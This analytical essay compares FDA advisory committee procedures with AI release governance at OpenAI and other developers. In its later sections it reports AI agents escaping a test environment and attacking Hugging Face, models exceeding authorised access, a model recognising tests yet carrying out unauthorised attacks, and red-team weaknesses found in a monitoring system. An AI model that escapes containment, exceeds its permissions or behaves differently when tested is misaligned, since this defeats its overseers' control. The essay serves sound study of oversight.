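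Under the new procedure, members vote at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. The FDA then reads each name and vote into the record, and members can explain their votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 drug and device meetings held before and after the change. The next table shows the main differences. A boxed warning is the strongest warning the FDA requires on a drug's label.

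| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | About 45% | About 26% |
| New drugs the committee recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

After allowing for differences between the meetings, the estimated fall in unanimity was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%. More than half of this fall seems to have come from changes in the discussion rather than in the vote itself. Discussions were broader after the change, as measured by software that estimated how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning. Members also addressed more of their questions to one another by name and shared the speaking time more equally. The proposed explanation is that people who can't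 wait to see how their colleagues vote have more reason to ask them beforehand.

The second row bears most directly on whether committees take too much risk. Committees recommended approval slightly more often when members voted simultaneously, although the difference could be chance. Critics of the FDA had suspected that conformity helped the drug companies, in which case simultaneous voting should have led to fewer recommendations for approval. Conformity seems to have made committees look more certain without making them accept more risk on average.

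The improvement in safety is less certain. Drugs approved later have had less time for safety problems to emerge. An analysis that allowed for this still found fewer new boxed warnings, but no statistically clear change in withdrawals, which were very rare. Every committee changed its procedure at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA tightened its rules on financial conflicts of interest at about the same time. The researchers also could not count the good drugs that committees wrongly opposed, because few of those reach the market.

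The device panels also complicate the comparison. Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels*, date these panels' move to simultaneous blind voting to 2010, when the FDA also began asking for separate votes on safety, effectiveness and the balance between benefit and risk. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers the heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005, when some votes were already simultaneous. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority under both sequential and simultaneous voting, whereas herding should have made late voters join the majority. But this analysis left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete.

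### Financial ties and secret ballots

Ten of the 32 members who considered Vioxx in 2005 had financial ties to drug companies, most of them to Pfizer, which made two similar drugs under review at the same meeting. The FDA limits such ties but may grant waivers, because the doctors who know most about a disease have often worked for the companies that develop treatments for it.

Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, explain why a secret ballot would help with some ties to drug companies but not others. A doctor who hopes for more paid trial work may worry that the company will see a vote against its drug, and secrecy would remove that worry. A doctor who owns the company's shares gains from approval even if nobody learns how the members voted, and only an open vote lets outsiders notice the connection. The FDA says it uses open voting so that the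 public can match each opinion to the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa call the current method "secret-public" because votes stay hidden from other members until everyone has voted and then become public.

The evidence that financial ties change votes is mixed. In 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it, while members who also had ties to its competitors were not. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. It reports the opposite link under a broader definition, possibly because that definition includes people who work for many companies and so have no particular reason to favour one. The paper also reports that members' expertise influenced votes more than conflicts did.

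Removing everyone with a conflict of interest could also remove useful knowledge. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, discussions covered more varied topics when members declared larger conflicts. A reasonable compromise would be to let these experts present evidence and answer questions but not vote, which is already the industry representative's role.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and its advisers was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, but found signs of a benefit in one of them when it analysed more of the data. Patients had no other treatment that might slow the disease.

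The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings* reports that ten of the 11 committee members voted against the drug in November 2020. They were voting on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh member was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because it affects something reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. This drug reduced the amyloid plaques that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether that effect was good enough. Several members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. Kesselheim later co-wrote the study by Daval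 and colleagues, so one of the main sources of statistics on these committees has an author with a public position in the dispute.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited its coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people received the drug. In January 2024, Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments. It also ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, so the commercial failure does not prove that the committee was right.

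The case shows that a decision-maker can accept more risk than its advisers without disputing their reading of the evidence. The committee judged whether the trials had shown a benefit, and the FDA decided that a weaker kind of evidence was enough. If the FDA had asked the committee about the plaques before approval, it would have learned whether the members also objected to that standard.

Aducanumab received unusual attention, but the FDA has also approved other drugs after a negative vote. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, lists examples including eteplirsen, approved in 2016, and oliceridine, approved in 2020.

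### What caution costs

Patients can also lose from a negative vote. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against. The 626-day gap gives a sense of how long people may wait, but it does not measure how much delay the votes caused, because the drugs with negative votes probably had weaker evidence to begin with.

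Suppose a drug would save 500 lives a year if it works, but would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed the danger if it does not. If the drug works, waiting 626 days to approve it would lose about 860 lives. Even if the wait were certain to reveal whether the drug works, immediate approval would be better if the drug had more than about a 54% chance of working. For a drug that relieves a mild complaint and saves no lives, waiting would be better at almost any odds.

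Daval and colleagues found six drugs that a committee first opposed and later supported, all of which the FDA then approved. Some of the first votes may have been false rejections, while others may have been right at the time and led companies to produce the missing evidence. The votes alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

Most patients who would have done better on an unapproved drug never find out, while those harmed by an approved one may appear in the news. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious. People who would benefit from a drug sometimes organise to draw attention to the harm of waiting. In the early 1990s, AIDS patients' groups demanded faster approval, as the drug industry had for years. A large majority of speakers at the public hearings support approval, which may partly correct for the agency's incentive to be too cautious.

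### Fewer meetings on individual drugs

The FDA isn't required to consult a committee on most new drugs, and it does so much less than it used to. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The number of drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the cost of preparing for meetings may be one reason, and that the agency may be relying more on its own reviewers. Fewer meetings would do little harm if the FDA still sent the hardest cases to a committee, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

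The FDA moved further away from these meetings in 2025. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive", according to the National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. He said he would rely more on expert panels, which he considered more spontaneous. The agency had also begun publishing the letters that explain why it rejected a drug, but Worst Pills, Best Pills objects that these do not provide an outside expert's opinion before the decision.

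Critics object to how the new panels select members and run meetings. A December 2025 Harvard Gazette interview describes committees with apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest", meaning that members seemed to have firm views on the subject already. The FDA announced a panel on menopause only days in advance, according to MedPage Today's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics*. Most of these objections come from people who want to keep the older committees. A quick discussion may be adequate for a general question about research, but it is a poor substitute for a vote on a particular drug if the organisers have chosen people who already agree, because like-minded groups are the most likely to become more extreme.

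### What makes the system work

FDA advisory committees seem to work best when the members, the company and the agency all know what they have to establish. American law requires substantial evidence, from properly controlled studies, that a drug does what its maker claims, so members can argue about the evidence and not just about how much risk they feel willing to take. They must still judge how many liver injuries a better painkiller is worth, but they do so after seeing evidence that the company had to produce and that the FDA's staff have analysed for themselves.

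Outside members can say no without endangering their jobs or a project they have worked on for years. Their independence is incomplete, because the agency picks them and some members hope for future work from the industry. The public record partly makes up for this by making officials accountable when they overrule a committee. It also allowed researchers to notice the unanimous votes, the financial ties and the approvals that went against advice. However, experts may hesitate to ask naive questions in public and on the record.

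Nobody has tested these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The separation between the seller and the decision-maker is probably the hardest to replace. FDA officials have reputations to protect, but they do not earn money from the drugs they approve. If Biogen had made the decision, it could have started selling aducanumab right after ten of the 11 experts voted against it.

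## How AI developers decide on a release

OpenAI both sells its models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. Its chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides after hearing from a committee of the company's leaders. The board can reverse that decision, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can delay or stop a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains most of the procedure. It deals with the risk of *severe harm*, meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause it: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold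 also needs them during development.

Staff test each new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

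The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI does not put a number on this, so two members who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to release the model. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

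### Who has the final say

Appendix B of the framework divides up the authority.

| Who | Role in a release | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model and the residual risk, and recommends what to do | Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it |
| The group's chair | Makes any final decision the group needs | Leadership appoints the chair and expects to rotate the role |
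| Chief executive or a delegate | Accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release the model | The board can reverse the decision |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Appendix B gives the power of reversal to the board, not to this committee |

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that it can renew. Appendix B does not set the number of members or a voting rule. Suppose four of five members think the safeguards are too weak, but the fifth, the chair, thinks they are good enough. The chair can settle the group's position in favour of release. OpenAI requires the group to give leadership its reasons, but Appendix B does not require the group to report how many members disagreed. A chair might well choose to follow the majority or pass on the objections anyway.

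Under Appendix B, the group also cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice. This weakens the group if leadership wants to release a model quickly, but it also lets leadership stop a release in an emergency without waiting for a meeting. The rule also leaves one identifiable person responsible for accepting the risk, which makes it harder to spread the blame across a committee.

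The independence of OpenAI's group is a bigger concern. Its members work for the company whose product they are judging, and the people they advise can replace them after a year. The FDA's advisers mostly have jobs elsewhere and serve for four years. Members of OpenAI's group may say what they think anyway, and they probably know the models far better than outsiders would, but they could risk more by objecting than the FDA's advisers do.

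### The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of its board in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

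The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the reorganisation. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. When the company's directors make safety decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

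Appendix B is older than these agreements and does not mention the committee's new powers, so someone who read only that document would underestimate the committee's authority. The limits of that authority are still unclear because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models many times and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever the company proposes. But his testimony is not enough to judge how strict the committee is, because that depends on how many releases it reviewed and what was wrong with the ones it delayed.

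Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to supervise a company like OpenAI. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

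OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he seems to meet the requirement. The committee now has a member who can question technical evidence in detail, although he cannot do the work of a full-time staff.

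Even a well-staffed committee can act only on what it is told. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaigners could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI was still testing these models, so a committee that met only to approve public releases might not have considered the danger in time.

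### Whether the 2025 rules still apply

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated the model. OpenAI has since made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing.

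The new framework does not seem to be public yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still classified a new model under the existing framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced models before continuing to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework for this. Appendix B therefore still appears to be the most detailed public account of who decides on a release.

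OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, raises some doubt about the Safety Advisory Group's role. It describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use inside the company to public release. The decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Under Appendix B, the group reviews every release the framework covers. If OpenAI chose "may" deliberately, that review has become optional. But "may" could also refer to the earlier stages, which Appendix B hardly covers, in which case the group's role may have grown.

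Reviewing a model in stages should help OpenAI catch problems before it has announced a launch date. It also creates a series of approvals like those at the Shoreham nuclear plant, where each approval made the project harder to stop.

### The team that assessed the risks

The Safety Advisory Group relies on other people to test the models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

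In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and the dispute is mainly about whether this still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of preparedness, has moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

The Next Web makes a reasonable case for the change, arguing that a central safety team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The risk is that nobody sees how the problems combine. A cyber specialist might consider a model's hacking skills manageable as long as the monitoring works, without knowing that a colleague has found that the model can evade it. Someone would have to bring both facts to the Safety Advisory Group, which might otherwise face a hidden profile.

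### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made three important decisions about its Astra models in August and September 2026. It explained the first in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI based its conclusion on test results and "expert assessments", but did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or any other committee.

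On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Jain and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, spoke to reporters about the decision, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

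This was the first real test of the rules for Critical models. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not specify any. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain objects that the company instead improvised its safeguards for Astra. OpenAI did pause the riskier work and strengthen the safeguards before the release. But a standard written for a model the company already wants to release is a weaker check than one written in advance.

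The third decision concerned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release it had planned for October. Reuters summarised the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In its November account, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

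Jain had described a similar difficulty when discussing the first Astra model. She said that models should "know your bounds" but that deciding where those bounds lie could be complicated. Neither she nor Glaese was talking about GPT-6.1 Astra, so their comments do not explain who decided to hold it back or why.

There seems to be no public record of what any committee did. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against the release, or it may have supported the release and been overruled by the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee could have demanded the delay, or executives could have made the decision before either body met. Kolter testified before this decision, so his testimony doesn't cover it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons, but not that its committees make it more cautious.

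### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Some of OpenAI's procedure comes from other developers or resembles theirs. OpenAI notes in its Preparedness Framework that its two reports parallel those in the early 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

These similarities concern the evidence, not the authority to act on it. Two companies could use identical reports while one leaves the decision to its chief executive and the other gives its board a veto. The similarities therefore don't show that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta has an equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group, or that its members would have the same powers. Still, OpenAI is not the only developer that needs some effective check. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and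 Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Laws, agreements and outside auditors

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

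The newer framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must write down why it considers that risk acceptable and what could make that judgment outdated, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. For the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The framework does not give that board an explicit veto over releases, and it refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on how OpenAI decides.

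Not For Private Gain calls this document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the document leaves out the promise to halt development of Critical models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. The difference matters because OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework. Such penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. The reference to Appendix B partly answers the criticism, but it is unclear whether a company could face a penalty for ignoring a procedure that its legal framework only mentions.

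The agreements with the two attorneys general go further, since they cover a particular committee, its powers and the independence of its members, but they apply only to OpenAI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that signed, but not Microsoft.

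OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave four organisations access to its laboratories. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could work against their developers without the safeguards detecting it.

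Apollo has published some of its terms with OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

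thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. The published terms instead offer access "based on what each evaluation needs". This could still be enough for a narrow question, but an assessor with limited access may not discover which questions to ask. The assessors' job is also to investigate and report, so their findings will affect a release only if the people deciding on it pay attention.

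Parts of this process could become more formal. In September, OpenAI announced support for four California bills, including SB 813 on a system of independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the case reaches trial, witnesses may have to explain what OpenAI's committees knew about those incidents and what they recommended.

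## What the evidence implies for AI release committees

If OpenAI's executives have to testify about what their committees knew, outsiders will get a rare look at how a release committee works. There seems to be very little research on real release committees. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the rules often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. These scores only rate documents, and a company's committees may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

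For now, predictions about release committees have to rely on evidence from students, juries, courts and drug panels. These predictions are most convincing when a release committee shares relevant conditions with the groups studied, for example if its members all read the same report or if it advises someone who can overrule it.

### Who chooses the members

After discussion, groups tend to move further in the direction most of their members already lean, so whoever appoints a release committee may also be choosing which way it will shift. The evidence for this tendency is strong for opinions and ratings but less consistent for choices between lotteries. Appointments matter even without discussion, because majority voting amplifies the more common view among the people the company recruits.

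A committee of people who worry about AI risks may therefore become more cautious as its members talk, and the added caution is not always an improvement. Suppose the members first require a 95% chance of safety, then persuade one another to require 98%. They have gone from treating a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection to treating it as 49 times as bad. They may have good reasons for the change, but they should be able to say what those reasons are.

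A person's general outlook on AI is a poor guide to their opinion of a particular model. An engineer who worries about AI may still trust the filters on a new model after spending months building them. A company that wants a committee with mixed views could ask candidates to judge several past releases in private, then appoint people who disagreed with each other.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider how a company could set up a separate board to review releases and other risky decisions. They suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members. If the board then appoints its own successors, the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. They would also bar the company from removing members over the substance of their decisions. When Google chose the first members of an advisory council on AI, it included two controversial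 people. Employees petitioned against them, and the council closed a week after Google had announced it.

These rules would protect a board's independence but not the variety of its members' views. Members who choose their own successors may prefer people who think like them, and the board could then become more extreme without any pressure from the company. Letting an outside body fill some seats would reduce this danger.

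### Agreement about the same report

Five members who read the same test report should not become more confident just because they all found it reassuring. If there is a 10% chance that the report is misleading in a way no reader could detect, that chance is still 10% after all five agree. This follows from probability, so it does not depend on whether AI researchers behave like student subjects.

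AI tests can mislead in this way. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, although it carried out unauthorised attacks anyway.

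Suppose that 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a test, and that the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1 before testing. A pass raises the odds to 24 to 1, or a 96% probability. But if half of the unsafe models that would otherwise fail recognise the test and pass, 65% of unsafe models pass, and a pass raises the odds to about 11 to 1, or 92%. A committee that requires 95% would release the model if it ignored this effect, but not if it accounted for it.

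Agreement about a shared report can still be useful evidence. A statistician may check the sample while a security specialist checks whether the attacks were realistic, and their joint approval is better evidence than either opinion alone. They can catch each other's independent mistakes in reading the report, but they cannot tell what a test nobody ran would have found.

The same distinction applies to outside reviewers. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research relied substantially on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A reviewer can find gaps in such a report's reasoning but adds more by running new tests. In one exercise listed by METR (2026), a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its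 own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that one reason for outside assessments is to protect against blind spots. A release committee could therefore ask which results came from people who designed their own tests, and count all the other results as one source.

### Reviewing a model after paying to train it

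When a committee reviews a finished model, the company has already paid for most of the work. Experiments on sunk costs suggest this could make members more willing to approve the model, although replications have had mixed results.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives a reason to expect the problem in AI companies. The people who test a model during training have often built it themselves, and they may play down worrying results because they want to release it quickly. A pause would also be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are adequate.

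Past spending does not settle the matter, however, because companies sometimes withhold expensive models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic had still not released its Mythos model, while OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5, which was about as good at cyberattacks, and released it. Both companies had presumably spent heavily, so something other than training costs explains why only OpenAI released its model.

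These cases are weaker counterexamples than they look, because a company can withhold a model without wasting the money it spent on training. Jackson reports that OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so its leaders could refuse to release Astra without admitting that the training had been for nothing. Abandoning the base model would be a harder test of their willingness to stop.

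Much of the pressure to release also comes from what a company could lose by waiting. Some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that releases a model to avoid losing customers may be reckless, but it is not making a sunk-cost error, because the loss would be a real consequence of waiting. Bringing in reviewers who had no part in the training would not remove this motive.

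An earlier review, with stopping criteria fixed before training, would help with both problems. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

### Advice that leaders can reject

If leaders can overrule a committee, a stricter voting rule protects the public less than it seems to. Consider the five-member committee whose members each miss 30% of dangers. If its decisions were final, 16% of unsafe products would be released under majority rule, and 0.24% if release required a unanimous vote. If leaders overruled half of all refusals, whether or not the product was safe, those figures would rise to 58% and 50%.

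Leaders are unlikely to overrule a committee so often or so blindly. Of the new drugs that received a negative committee vote, the FDA had approved only 12% a year later, and Zico Kolter testified that nobody at OpenAI resisted his committee's requests. Overruling a committee can also be embarrassing, more so if the vote was unanimous. The voting rule and the vote count may therefore still affect the decision, especially if the company has to publish them.

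Members can make themselves harder to ignore by threatening to resign, but they can carry out the threat only once. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations were a public protest, but they effectively ended the board.

Schuett and colleagues discuss a stronger arrangement in which a contract makes an outside board's decisions binding. The company's directors could overrule the board only with a majority at least as large as the board's. If the board voted 7 to 3 against a release, for example, at least 70% of the directors would have to vote for it. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose such a powerful board. A company willing to accept the penalty for breaking the contract could still go ahead with a release.

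### How AI release differs from drug approval

Critics compare the current system to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The comparison fairly describes who decides, but drugs and AI models differ in ways that affect how a committee should work.

| | New drug in the United States | Frontier AI model |
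|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA officials, who earn nothing from sales | The developer's leaders, sometimes subject to its board |
| Evidence required | Substantial evidence from controlled studies that the drug works | Tests that the developer mostly chooses, judged against its own rules |
| Who checks it | FDA staff, who analyse the data themselves | The developer's staff, and any outsiders it invites |
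| What the public sees | Briefing documents, a transcript and named votes, if a committee meets | Whatever reports the developer publishes, but no committee votes |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Sales can stop, but patients may already have suffered harm | The developer can close access to a model on its own computers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded |

The difference in evidence between drug panels and AI committees may be the hardest to remove. A drug panel can ask whether a trial met an established standard. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Copying the FDA's committees would not give AI committees a standard to apply. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates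 its own published rules, which offers some help, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

A committee should need less certainty that a model is safe if the release can be undone. Suppose approving an unsafe model would cause a loss of 90 and rejecting a safe one a loss of 10, so the committee requires a 90% chance of safety. If the developer could withdraw the model in time to prevent two-thirds of the harm, the loss from approving an unsafe model would fall to 30 and the requirement to 75%. A committee should therefore be willing to approve a limited trial of a model that it would not let people download, since downloaded copies cannot be withdrawn.

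But withdrawal is least useful against the worst dangers. OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if the severe harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For these risks, the committee should not count on having time to reverse its decision.

The pace of AI development also makes the FDA's procedure hard to copy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, five or six would appear during the extra 626 days that drugs typically waited after a negative vote. A committee that took that long to gather evidence might end up judging a model that nobody wanted to use. Even so, a short delay to a model usually does less harm than a delayed drug does to a patient who is dying without treatment.

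### The case for one accountable decider

A company could ask a committee for advice but make one named person responsible for the decision, as OpenAI does with its chief executive. That person can act quickly in an emergency and cannot blame the decision on a vote. Groups in Wallach, Kogan and Bem's experiment also took more risk than men who decided alone on behalf of others. If the same happened in a company, replacing one decision-maker with a committee could lead the company to take more risk.

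However, a single decider can be unusually bold, and groups in the lottery experiment by Ambrus and colleagues curbed extreme choices. A chief executive also differs from a typical committee member because the job includes raising money and beating competitors. Groups can be held accountable too. Groups of mock prison administrators made less risky choices when they expected to account for them, so a company could get some of the benefit of individual accountability by recording each committee member's vote by name.

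The better arrangement may be to let one person decide but make good advice hard to ignore. The committee would report its vote and the reasons for any dissent, and the decider would have to answer them in writing before going ahead. The decider could still reject the advice, but could not later claim to have been unaware of it.

### Internal audit and embedded evaluators

These rules help little if the people at the top receive a flattering account of what happened below them. An *internal audit* team checks how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board instead of to the executives. Schuett argues that AI companies need one because part-time directors depend on information from the managers they supervise. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and check whether people had followed the safety rules more than superficially. Stelling and colleagues gave seven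 of the twelve companies zero on internal audit.

Gomez and colleagues add that auditors could examine safety committees, including how a company approves releases and who can override a refusal. They expect this to cost less and cause fewer delays than testing models, because it needs fewer AI specialists and the rules change more slowly. An auditor would also be well placed to keep members' written judgments from before a discussion, since the chair may not want to find out that discussion regularly moves the committee toward approval.

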